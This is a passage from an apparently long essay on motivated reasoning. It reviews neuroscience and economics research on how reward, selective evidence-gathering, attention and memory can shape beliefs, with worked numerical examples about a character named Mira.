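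The rats that learned about C learned a true sequence, and X was neutral at the time, so none of this means that rats believed something false because it was pleasant. Dopamine seems to have affected how strongly they learned the sequence. If dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting many features of the world, including reward, the brain may resemble Dreamer, which also learns to predict sensations and rewards.

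There is a less reassuring possibility. The experimenters chose a pattern of activation similar to the one that rewards sometimes produce, and it made the rats learn a link that prediction error alone would not have taught them. Pleasant surprises might therefore strengthen learning about whatever accompanies them, while disappointments, which reduce dopamine activity, might weaken it. Suppose that each smile from Tom changes Mira's belief twice as much as each wince. Her estimate q would then settle where

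0.3 × 2 × (1 − q) = 0.7 × q

which again gives about 0.46. Although she learned only from things that happened, reward would have distorted her belief directly by changing the learning rule. These experiments did not compare learning from pleasant and unpleasant surprises in this way, so the distortion remains conjectural.

The risk would be smaller if dopamine carried different information to different parts of the brain. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* describes an experiment in which thirsty mice learned that a tone came before water. The experimenters then sometimes gave water unexpectedly or replaced it with a puff of air. Dopamine signals in some regions depended more on the physical strength of the stimulus, and in others more on the reward prediction error. A region that learns about sensations might therefore receive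 a signal that reward affects only slightly. However, the strength of a stimulus is not an error in predicting it, so this experiment doesn't show that such regions learn without bias.

*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025), a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, examines what dopamine contributes to learning "beyond value". If dopamine carried only a single error about value, as the older view held, it would be much easier to argue that the brain keeps reward and belief separate.

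### Maps and perception that adapt to reward

Reward can also change how the brain represents places. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced locations. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues recorded these cells while rats learned three new food locations each day (*The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, 2019). Many of the places where the cells fired moved toward the food, and the resulting deformations of the grid were long-lasting.

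This movement of the firing fields might be a distortion. If the rest of the brain still treated the map as a regular grid, the rat would misjudge its position near the food. But if the rest of the brain adjusted to the new map, the shift could help the rat locate itself near places that matter. The movement alone doesn't show which of these happened.

*Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* (2019), by William Butler and colleagues, provides better evidence on this. The researchers compared rats searching freely for scattered food with rats returning to a remembered reward location. The rats' entorhinal map of space changed in the second task, and the researchers could work out a rat's position near the reward more accurately from the activity of its neurons. At least in this experiment, reward made the map more informative about the real world where precision was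 useful.

Human vision seems to adapt in a similar way. In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (2023), Jonathan Schaffner and colleagues asked people to judge the orientation of striped patterns under different payment rules. The rules changed how people encoded the orientations, in ways that helped them earn more, and brain scans showed effects in early visual areas. Because the brain's capacity is limited, representing some differences more precisely can make others less precise. A person with less precise perception has to rely more on what usually happens, which can produce systematic errors, though not necessarily toward what the person would like to believe.

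The claim that the cortex learns by prediction alone is therefore too strong. Dopamine takes part in learning about neutral events, and reward affects which places and sights the brain represents most precisely. But none of these experiments found an animal or a person predicting something false because it would be good if it were true, as Eysenbach's model did with the puck. This evidence fits Byrnes's narrower claim that beliefs do not necessarily move in whatever direction increases reward.

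Most of these experiments, however, were not designed to detect errors that favor pleasant outcomes, so the absence of such errors is only weak evidence that reward doesn't bias predictive learning. A better test would be to show animals two neutral events equally often, pairing one with an unexpected reward and the other with an equally surprising disappointment, while keeping their attention to both equal. If the animals came to expect the rewarded event more often than the other, reward would have biased their learning.

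## Choosing what to observe

Even with a perfect learning rule, an agent can learn only from the data it gets. Reward trains the agent's decisions, which affect where it is, what it looks at, what it reads and whom it talks to. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes calls this a loophole through which desires can manipulate beliefs.

The man who searches for fifty stories about violent socialists uses this loophole. Every story may be true, but he could have found as many about violent members of almost any large group. He learns that violent socialists exist but learns very little about how common they are.

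He doesn't have to avoid the book deliberately. Byrnes points out that people learn from experience that making an honest effort to understand a good argument against their beliefs sometimes leads them to doubt those beliefs. Doubt can be unpleasant, because friends may lose respect for the doubter or because he will have to rethink everything related to the belief. People are good at planning ahead, so the prospect of this unpleasantness makes even opening the book unappealing, and he doesn't read it. This can happen even to someone who wishes he wanted to read it.

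### Asking only one of two groups

Suppose Mira wonders what share of the people she knows approve of her. Half of them sing in her choir and the other half are her neighbours. In the choir 90% approve, but only 10% of the neighbours do, so the overall figure is 50%. Mira enjoys hearing that people approve of her, so she asks only the choir.

If her model treats the answers as a sample of everyone she knows, it will predict that any acquaintance, including a neighbour, approves with probability 0.9. Prediction error won't correct this, because 0.9 is right for the people she asks. By the logarithmic score used earlier for Tom's smiles, the model averages −0.33 per answer with the choir, which is the best possible. It would average −2.08 with the neighbours, but she never asks them.

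A model that keeps track of whom she asked does better, because it predicts 90% approval for the choir and remains uncertain about the neighbours. If it initially treated every approval rate among the neighbours as equally likely, and doesn't use the choir's rate to predict theirs, its best estimate for the neighbours is still 50%, and its estimate for everyone is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. That is too high, but the model allows for any overall figure between 45% and 95%, depending on how many neighbours approve. If 80% of the neighbours had approved of her, the same model would have underestimated her popularity, so its error doesn't depend on what she would like to be true.

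Keeping track does not replace the missing data. Mira's model could make up for the winces she missed by giving double weight to the ones she saw, but it can't do the same for the neighbours' answers because it has none.

### What choosing evidence cannot do

An ideal Bayesian is a reasoner who gives every possibility a probability and revises it exactly as probability theory requires, taking into account how the evidence reached her. Such a reasoner can choose her evidence however she likes, but she cannot expect the choice to move her belief, on average, in the direction she wants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the rules of probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H can be true together with E or without it, so

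P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is her belief before she looks, and the right side is the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. The two sides are always equal, so any chance of becoming more confident comes with a chance of becoming less confident. If the good news is likely, it can raise her belief only a little, and the unlikely bad news will lower it a lot.

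Applied to the search for violent socialists, the equation leaves very little for the man to learn. Say he starts with a probability of 0.3 that socialists are more violent than other people. He reckons that the search will turn up fifty stories with probability 0.99 if this is true and 0.98 if it is false. When the stories appear, his belief should become

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.302

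If the search had failed to find fifty stories, his belief should have dropped to about 0.18. The tiny rise was very likely and the larger fall very unlikely, so they cancel out exactly when weighted by probability. If he is convinced by his reading, he has mistakenly treated stories he went looking for as if they had reached him by chance.

Yudkowsky gives an older example of people who broke the rule. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They said a wicked life showed that a woman was a witch, and that a good life showed it too, because witches try to seem virtuous. Someone who heard about a single case would hear only one of these arguments and might find it plausible, but Spee saw many cases and heard both.

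The rule covers only what a reasoner can expect from her own beliefs. Someone who knows more than she does may be able to predict which way her belief will move. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in economic theory, proves that under certain conditions one person should expect better information to move another person's estimate towards the first person's. A friend who knows what the neighbours think could confidently predict that asking them would lower Mira's estimate of her popularity.

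Reward can also shape what Mira observes even when she has no expectations about her beliefs. A few pleasant conversations at choir practice and a few awkward ones on the stairs would be enough to give her the habit of asking only the choir. Such habits are consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which implies that a reasoner who fully allows for her habit won't expect it to mislead her in a particular direction.

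### What choosing evidence can do

An agent who chooses what to observe can't change the average of the beliefs she might end up with, but she can change their spread, and reward can depend on the spread. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone can gain by choosing the spread. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the results honestly.

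With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty (30%) and half innocent (3/7 of 70%). The judge's probability of guilt becomes 0.5, just enough to convict, in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. Her average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. She convicts twice as many people as she would after a perfect investigation, even though she reasons flawlessly and knows the prosecutor's strategy.

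The same person can choose what evidence to gather and form a belief from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their result and economic models in which people care directly about what they believe and choose their information accordingly. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 30% chance that Tom likes her cooking, and she feels good whenever she puts that chance at 50% or more. If she asks him bluntly and he answers truthfully, she has a 30% chance of feeling good. She could instead ask, "That wasn't too bad, was it?" If Tom likes her cooking, he will certainly agree, and if he doesn't, he will agree out of politeness 3 times in 7. His agreement would raise her estimate to 50%, so she now has a 60% chance of feeling good.

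Her beliefs after the gentle question are accurate in the sense that Tom does like her cooking in half of the cases where she ends up at 0.5. But she has learned less than she would have learned from the blunt question. Reward has affected what she knows without making her too optimistic on average, and you couldn't detect this effect from her beliefs alone.

The best question depends on how reward varies with belief. If Mira's pleasure rose in proportion to her probability that Tom likes her cooking, no question would change her average pleasure, and she would have no reason to prefer one to another. If instead she felt good whenever that probability was above 0.5, and it was already 0.6, a question could only take her pleasure away. With this second kind of reward, a doubtful person would therefore choose a gentle question, and a confident one might ask nothing. More generally, Kamenica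 and Gentzkow show that providing no information is best when the payoff is a concave function of belief, meaning that a fall in belief lowers the payoff more than an equal rise increases it. Full information is best when the payoff is convex, so that a rise in belief increases the payoff more than an equal fall lowers it.

Few people can adjust a question until it gets a polite yes exactly 3 times in 7. But they can choose whom to ask and how bluntly, and they can learn from experience which questions tend to get pleasant answers.

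### How avoidance preserves bad impressions

Choosing observations for reward can also produce beliefs that nobody would want. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell (2005) notes that people are more likely to keep seeing someone who made a good impression. Mistaken bad impressions therefore tend to last, like Mira's low opinion of the café she gave up on.

An example shows the size of the effect. Mira moves to a new town and meets 100 people. A meeting with any of them goes well half the time, and she judges each person by the share of their meetings that went well. After one meeting each, she sees again only the 50 people whose first meeting went well. Half of those second meetings go well, so she now rates 25 people at 100%, 25 at 50%, and the other 50 at 0%. Her average impression is 37.5%, although the true figure is 50%. If she had had to meet everyone twice, her average would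 have been 50%.

Mira wanted to find good company and made every choice for the sake of pleasant meetings, yet she ends up with too low an opinion of the townspeople. The distortion is indirect, as in the search for violent socialists, but here it moves her belief away from what she wanted to be true.

Denrell uses this mechanism to explain several known biases. People who live or work near each other, or who are socially similar, keep meeting regardless of their first impressions, so their bad impressions get more chances to change. This could explain why people judge those close by more favourably, and why they think worse of members of other groups even without wanting to. It could also explain why Mira is unpopular on her own street. If her neighbours came to dislike her after one noisy party and have avoided her since, they have had no chance to find out that they were wrong.

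Mira's mistake in the new town is partly to treat one bad meeting as conclusive. A more careful reasoner would remain uncertain about the 50 people she dropped. But Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that systematic errors can remain even when people process their information perfectly and know how they came by it. This requires an "interested" search, in which people care about the outcomes they get while learning. A rational person can then come to favour options that are easier to get information about, such as popular ones or members of her own group.

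This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because that rule concerns the average over everything the reasoner thought possible, and only one of those possibilities is real. Suppose a colleague and a neighbour are both excellent company. Mira sees the colleague every day, so she will discover this about the colleague. If her first conversation with the neighbour goes badly, she may sensibly stop there and never find out. If both were dull, she would discover that about the colleague but might remain slightly too hopeful about the neighbour. These errors balance when she averages over all the possibilities in advance. They don't balance in a town where most people are good company, and there she will tend to underrate the people she can avoid.

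### Investors who stop looking

People sometimes avoid bad news, but this avoidance has limits. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied how often people logged in to their retirement accounts at Vanguard, an American investment company, in 2007 and 2008. From about 1.17 million investors, they randomly sampled 100,000 who did not get quarterly statements by post, so that logins gave a fuller record of when people looked at their money.

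Investors logged in 9.5% less often on days after the Dow Jones index fell than on days after it didn't. Falls over the preceding week and month also reduced logins. Few of these logins can have been for trading, because in two years the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one. Investors who held only bonds, however, logged in more when the stock market was down. This fits the idea that people look when they expect to enjoy what they see.

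The avoidance had limits. People tended to log in more after a one-day fall of more than about 3% than after a day without any change. During the crash of late 2008, many people checked their accounts even though the news had left little doubt about what they would find. Sicherman and colleagues also mention a smaller study that found mixed results.

The investors could hardly avoid knowing that the market had fallen, so not logging in probably did little to change their belief that they had lost money. It did spare them the exact figure and the experience of looking at it. *Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the pleasure of learning something new from the pleasure of attending to something one already knows. In login data from a brokerage, investors gave disproportionate attention to good news about their stocks that they already knew.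 Some of the fall in logins after bad days may therefore have little to do with what people come to believe.

Looking less can still affect what people do. Quispe–Torreblanca and colleagues found that selective attention changed how investors traded by changing when they logged in. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who avoided checking their accounts when markets fell also traded less at those times. They suggest this may even have helped, since people who don't look can't sell in a panic.

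### Declining a test that would settle the matter

Medical testing is a better case, because a test can reveal something the patient doesn't know. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene for it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, report that the disease reduces healthy life expectancy to about age 50. A genetic test predicts the disease perfectly and is quick and inexpensive, yet fewer than 10% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms. The data cover about 1,000 at-risk Americans, according to CNN (2016).

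Declining the test has practical disadvantages. People who know their result can plan their lives around it. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) reports that trials of treatments for people without symptoms accept only those who have taken the test.

Someone who reasons perfectly could still decline the genetic test. Suppose a person's peace of mind is 10 if she knows she is free of the gene, 0 if she knows she has it, and 8 while there is an even chance. The test would give her 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5, so she is better off not knowing unless the practical benefits of the test outweigh the loss. Her payoff is concave, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no information is best for such payoffs. She has chosen her data based on how she will feel, but her belief is still accurate, because without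 the test she should think her risk is 50%.

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that many untested people at risk put their chance of having the disease far below its objective value. Avoiding the test explains their uncertainty but cannot by itself explain their optimism. They might also dwell on days when they feel well or give reassuring signs too much weight.

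Oster and colleagues explain the optimism with a model in which people in effect choose their beliefs, weighing the comfort of hope against the harm of acting on a false belief. That would be much closer to wishful thinking than to choosing what to observe. There is also a medical explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking. Huntington's itself can reduce patients' awareness of their condition, a possibility that *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* examines. If the disease is already affecting some untested people, they may miss early signs that a doctor would notice.

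### Paying to know and paying not to know

Laboratory experiments can remove the practical value of information and measure how much people want it for its own sake. In 2018 Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot gave 62 people a series of lotteries, some of which they would probably win and some of which they would probably lose. The participants chose whether to learn each result. Every lottery ran regardless, and they received their total winnings at the end, so not looking could not save them any money. ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2018) reports that people would pay to learn about good outcomes in advance and to remain ignorant of bad ones.

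The researchers scanned the brains of 36 participants during the task. When people had the chance to learn about a favourable lottery, activity in two regions of the reward system resembled the response to rewards such as money, but the chance to learn about an unfavourable lottery did not produce this pattern. The signal was separate from the response to winning or losing, and it predicted how much people preferred to know. Byrnes's loophole depends on this kind of signal, which could reinforce looking in some places and not in others before any news arrives.

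Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, tested what dopamine contributes to this preference. They analysed data from 232 people who invested in a simulated stock market. Participants each chose two of five stocks and then saw whether the market had gone up or down. They could bid up to 99 pence to see the value of their portfolio or to keep it hidden, and higher bids were more likely to succeed. The information was useless because participants could not change their investments in response.

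The half of participants who had taken a placebo paid to know the result on about 71 of 200 trials, paid to remain ignorant on about 28, and bid nothing on about 94. They bid about 18 pence on average to know and 11 pence to remain ignorant. They were keener to know when the market had risen than when it had fallen. They would pay more to see the result after larger rises, but larger falls did not noticeably increase their interest.

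The other half had taken L-DOPA, a drug that enhances dopamine function. They wanted information just as often, but they no longer showed a clear preference for good news, because they would pay more to know about losses when the fall was larger. The drug did not change how well they expected their investments to have done. Dopamine seems to affect which news people seek without making them more optimistic about it, although the statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was modest.

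### Curiosity against avoidance

In Vellani and colleagues' placebo group, people paid for information more than twice as often as they paid to avoid it. Curiosity can be strong even when the information is useless and unpleasant to get. In the experiment described in *When knowledge hurts*, people could accept pain to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery straight away. The result was already fixed, and they could do nothing with it. They were less willing when the pain was more intense, but they still accepted a high level of pain on nearly half of the trials.

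Other experiments separate curiosity from the wish for good news by varying both how uncertain an outcome is and how pleasant it is likely to be. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, participants saw a vase of red and blue marbles, each colour worth a certain gain or loss, and rated how curious they were about which marble would come out. In a later experiment, they could see the marble only if they waited. Both uncertainty and the prospect of a gain affected how much people wanted to know. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* measured the same desire by how much physical effort people would make to learn a lottery's outcome early. The model that best fitted their choices included both a value for reducing uncertainty and a preference for good news over bad.

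A toy version of such a model shows how the two motives might interact when Mira decides whom to ask. Let p be her probability that a member of some group will say he approves of her, and let the appeal of asking be

4p(1 − p) + (p − 0.5)

The first term is her curiosity, which is highest, at 1, when she has no idea what the answer will be and falls to 0 when she is certain. The second is the pleasantness of the answer she expects. For the choir, with p = 0.9, the appeal is 0.76. For neighbours she knows nothing about, p = 0.5 and the appeal is 1, so she would ask them first. As their answers came in, p would fall towards 0.1, where the appeal is −0.04, and she would stop asking, though by then she would know roughly what they think.

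If Mira suspected from the start that only 10% of the neighbours approved of her, she would never ask them. Staying away would then preserve her pessimistic belief, whether or not it was true, as in Denrell's account. Avoidance is limited in how well it can protect a pleasant belief, because people who avoid a question when they expect bad news already believe the news is probably bad. Mira can become falsely optimistic about the neighbours only if her model leaves out why she didn't ask them, or if she avoids them for some other reason, such as an unexamined habit. Similarly, someone who stays away from a suffering friend spares himself the sight, but if he remembers why he stayed away, he has little reason to think the friend is well.

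Reward can also train people to look for the truth. Byrnes observes that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, even though checking might bring the unwelcome news that they have to go back for it. Someone who wrongly thinks he packed it gets wet, and after this happens a few times, he learns to check. Byrnes thinks that motivated reasoning is much more common in areas such as politics, where a false belief doesn't directly and immediately harm the believer. The man who has read fifty stories about violent socialists may never have an experience that teaches him to read anything else.

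## Attention and the choice of what to think about

Reward can also affect beliefs when the evidence is already in front of the agent. Tom may wince in plain view while Mira is thinking about the bread. The wince can correct her world model only to the extent that her brain processes it, which depends heavily on attention.

People can miss conspicuous events when they are attending to something else. Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, describe an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which students watched a film and counted basketball passes. A woman in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game, beat her chest and left, and 40% of the students didn't notice her. Presumably none of them had predicted a gorilla, so she should have caused a large prediction error. But the model can learn from that error only if the brain registers the gorilla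 well enough to compare her with its prediction.

According to Frank and Sabatinelli (2017), in *Primate Visual Perception*, research has consistently found stronger neural responses to things that people and animals attend to, and weaker responses to things they ignore. A simple way to put this into a learning rule is to multiply each correction by the attention behind it. Let q be Mira's probability that Tom will smile at a dish, x be 1 if he smiles and 0 if he winces, α her learning rate, and a her attention, between 0 and 1. After each dish,

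new q = q + αa(x − q)

If a = 0, she learns nothing. If she is tired and gives everything half her attention, q moves more slowly but still settles around 0.30, the true frequency of Tom's smiles. If she gives winces a third of the attention she gives smiles, q settles at about 0.56, just as it would if she missed two winces in three. This requires her attention to respond to a wince before she has fully taken it in, as when she sees the corners of his mouth turn down and looks at her bowl.

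### Voluntary and involuntary attention

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes calls attention voluntary when the brain's main reinforcement learning system directs it through valence. You attend to something because you want to, even if you wish you didn't want to. All other attention is involuntary, and his simplest example is a very itchy arm. He thinks the itch signal travels from the nerves to the brainstem, which then acts directly on the pathways that control the cortex's attention. Reward doesn't have to be involved, and you attend to the itch even though thinking about it is unpleasant.

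Bad news may draw attention as a threat but lose it to more rewarding stimuli. *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* describes experiments in which people's eyes moved faster and more accurately toward stimuli associated with a reward. But the brain also gives priority to threats. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* summarises earlier work in which erotic and threatening pictures both activated visual and emotional areas of the brain. This activation depended on how much the pictures mattered, not just on how pleasant they were.

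In a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Byrnes writes that the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, seems to control what a person attends to within a scene. As far as he can tell, its dopamine signal rewards it when something scary or exciting happens, not when life is going well, so noticing a lion is rewarding. He thinks the main reward signal drives decisions such as whether to open an email. If he is right, someone who is excellent at spotting lions could still avoid opening letters from the tax office.

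Anxious rumination is a harder case for Byrnes's theory. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. According to the theory, the brain should discard these thoughts because they all have negative valence. Byrnes doesn't believe the parent secretly wants the child to be in danger, and he accepts that the case is an exception to his usual rule.

He explains the parent's recurring unpleasant thoughts by treating attention as a constraint on which thoughts can occur. Anxiety holds the parent's attention involuntarily, so every thought has to be about that feeling and its likely causes. The brain discards the thought of an injury because it is unpleasant, but the next thought has to meet the same constraint, so the parent thinks of an arrest instead. If only one thought fits the constraint, that thought returns each time the brain discards it.

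This lets unwelcome possibilities come to mind in a way that reward cannot easily prevent. The parent's beliefs can still be inaccurate, though, because an hour spent imagining injuries and arrests, without considering late buses or flat phone batteries, is as one-sided as an hour of pleasant daydreaming.

### Seeing what one hopes to see

If wishes can direct attention, they might also affect what people see. In Balcetis and Dunning's first experiment, students expected a computer to assign them either fresh orange juice or a chunky, foul-smelling green smoothie by showing a letter or a number. Instead, it showed a figure that could be either a B or a 13 for 0.4 seconds, then appeared to crash. Of the students who needed a letter to get the juice, 72% reported a B and none reported a 13. Of those who needed a number, 61% reported a 13 and 24% a B. The others said they had seen nothing.

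These percentages leave out 25 of the 88 students, including 15 who noticed that the figure was ambiguous, though counting those 15 did not change the pattern. The students might also have lied to get the juice, so the researchers showed 28 others an unmistakable B or 13. All of them reported it correctly, even when it meant drinking the smoothie. But students who wouldn't lie about an unmistakable figure might still have lied about an ambiguous one, because that is a much less blatant lie.

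A later experiment had a better check for lying. The figure could be seen as a horse or a seal, and after it disappeared, the experimenter said she had mixed up the rules, so the animal the student had hoped for now meant drinking the smoothie. Students who were lying to avoid the smoothie should then have reported the other animal. All 13 students who had hoped for a farm animal still reported a horse. Of the 14 who had hoped for a sea creature, 4 reported a seal, 8 a horse and 2 nothing. The original wish seems to have made a difference, but the evidence for this depends on the four students who reported a seal.

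In 2019 the psychologist Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues tried to separate what people see from what they report seeing. Thirty people in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and judged which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet on the answer. Participants won or lost 40 cents depending on whether the bet was correct, and earned 10 cents for judging the picture correctly. The actual mixture settled the bet regardless of their judgement, so a biased judgement could only lose them money. Their judgements still leaned toward the answer they wanted. When an opponent placed the bet, they leaned away from the answer it named, so the bias did not come from simply having read that word.

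Leong's team analysed these judgements with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. In simplified form, the total in favour of the wanted answer after n moments is

z + (x₁ + b) + (x₂ + b) + … + (xₙ + b)

where each x is the evidence from one moment. A positive z is a head start, which makes a person readier to give the wanted answer before seeing anything. A positive b tilts the evidence itself. The head start matters less as evidence comes in, but b adds to the total every moment, much as pleasure distorted Mira's belief permanently when it counted at every dinner. The model that best fitted people's choices and reaction times had both. People with a larger tilt also showed more activity typical of the wanted category in visual areas of the brain, while the head start went with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part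 of the reward system. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review, likewise concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through distinct neural systems.

Others doubt that wishes affect perception at all. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), argue that none of the hundreds of studies claiming such effects provides compelling evidence, because of a few recurring mistakes. One is to mistake a change in judgement for a change in what someone sees. Another, as Discover's *Cognition and perception are separate after all* explains, is to mistake an effect of attention for an effect on perception. The article considers attention a weak point in their argument, since people can direct it deliberately. Byrnes's argument hardly depends on whether attention counts as part of perception, because a wish that acts through attention distorts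 beliefs only indirectly.

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tested this explanation by tracking people's eyes. Participants looked freely at ambiguous figures, including the B–13 and the horse–seal figure, and said when their perception switched. Their gaze moved to a different part of the figure shortly before most switches. Making people look at a particular spot changed what they saw in the B–13 figure, though not reliably in the horse–seal one. A wish could therefore change what people see by changing where they look. This could explain much of Leong's result, because his pictures stayed on the screen for four seconds. It is a less convincing explanation of Balcetis and Dunning's result, because their B–13 figure appeared for 0.4 seconds, long enough for perhaps one eye movement.

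In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues asked 20 people to follow two moving dots with their eyes and say which had gone faster. Each person could earn 10 cents for correctly choosing one dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the other. The unequal rewards biased their answers but not how fast their eyes followed the dots, which normally agrees closely with the speed people perceive. The researchers conclude that motivation had changed only the answers.

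That conclusion seems right for this task, but the payments made a biased answer sensible. Anyone less than 91% sure that the 1-cent dot was faster would earn more on average by choosing the other dot. Leong's participants had no such reason, so the dot task doesn't show that they merely reported what they wished were true. An experimenter looking for direct distortion would have to use Leong's payments while holding both gaze and attention constant, which neither team did.

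### Why plans are easier to make than to criticise

Attention also selects among thoughts, and Byrnes explains in detail how motivated reasoning works. In one example, someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. He holds the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and searches for a beginning that makes the whole plan plausible. Plausibility depends on his world model, so he can't simply imagine the coconut opening on command.

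The person has to keep searching for a while. In Byrnes's account, the valence of a combined thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose the thought of the open coconut has a valence of +5 and the idea of hitting it with a rock has a valence of −1, because of the risk to his thumb. The combined thought has a valence of +4, so it persists and he keeps working out the details. Even dull or awkward ideas stay in his mind long enough for him to examine them, because each comes with the thought of the open coconut.

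Suppose someone has designed a widget and asks how it might fail. They have to hold on to the thought "and then the widget will fail", which is worth −5 because a failure would be embarrassing and mean a lot of work. If they have an interesting idea about a weak hinge, worth +2, the combined thought is still worth −3 and their brain tends to drop it. They may avoid the question altogether or stop at the first excuse. Byrnes points out that organisations often give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail.

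This process can distort beliefs even when the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose Mira's next dinner could go well in ten ways and badly in ten, all equally likely. She enjoys planning it and thinks of eight of the good ones but two of the bad. If she judges her chances by what came to mind, she will put them at 80% instead of 50%, even though her model correctly assessed each one she considered. She could correct for this if she remembered how little time she had spent looking for problems, just as she could allow for having asked only her choir.

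What someone wants may not be obvious. Byrnes gives the example of small children who pretend they can't do something easy, and are good at finding ways to fail, because they want to prove that the adult's request was unreasonable. Hidden wishes make the theory harder to test, because they can explain almost any bias, and when people dwell on something they plainly don't want, involuntary attention can explain that too. An independent measure of anxiety would help, because if Byrnes is right, people should dwell on unwelcome possibilities when they feel bodily alarm and drop the ones they merely dislike.

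### When people stop looking

If unwelcome conclusions are unpleasant to hold in mind, people should look for ways out of them and settle quickly for welcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts, they told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watched for it to change colour. Some believed a change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Participants hoping for a change watched longer before accepting the result.

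In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on a series of cards. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him, according to Decision Science News, turned over a few and stopped.

But doubting a bad diagnosis can be reasonable. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that someone may seek a second opinion because a disease is rare rather than because it is unwelcome. If 1% of people have a deficiency and a test is wrong for 5% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, someone who tests positive has only a 16% chance of having it. She ought to question the result even if she doesn't care whether she has the deficiency.

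Gesiarz and colleagues designed a game to avoid this problem. Participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and decided whether they were in a telephone factory, which occasionally made televisions, or a television factory, which occasionally made telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked and earned points for a correct answer. They also gained points when they were in the factory they had "invested" in and lost points when they were in the other, regardless of their answer.

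The 84 participants needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the factory they wanted. They mistook 31% of the unwanted factories for wanted ones, and 25% of the wanted factories for unwanted ones. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern. As in Leong's study, the best model included both an initial bias toward the wanted conclusion and a bias in how participants accumulated evidence. The second bias might have come from paying more attention to the objects they were hoping for, but the experiment did not measure attention.

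An agent can stop gathering evidence early and still hold accurate probabilities. Mira might conclude that Tom likes her soup once she is 70% sure, but conclude that he dislikes it only once she is 90% sure. Her probabilities could be accurate throughout, though her favorable conclusions would be wrong more often than her unfavorable ones. She becomes overconfident if she later remembers concluding that Tom likes the soup but forgets that she was only 70% sure.

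### Bad news that fades

People can also search their memories selectively. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motives affect the strategies people use to retrieve, construct and evaluate beliefs. Someone wondering whether she is a good cook could remember a birthday cake that turned out well or a risotto she burnt, and she may remember more of the successes if she wants the answer to be yes.

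In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback about their performance on an intelligence test and compared their beliefs shortly afterwards with their beliefs a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect. Bad feedback also changed their beliefs at first, but a month later much of its effect had gone, and people remembered it less well than good feedback.

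Byrnes would expect the initial response from a model that learns from whatever arrives. His account of thinking can also explain why it fades. Recalling a bad result is unpleasant, so people do it less often, and memories they seldom revisit tend to weaken. Zimmermann found that incentives for accurate beliefs reduced the bias, which suggests that the bias depends on what people have reason to think about. But Zimmermann did not observe participants' thoughts during the month, so reward might instead have weakened the stored memory itself, which would be closer to direct distortion.

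### Alexander's partly reinforceable brain

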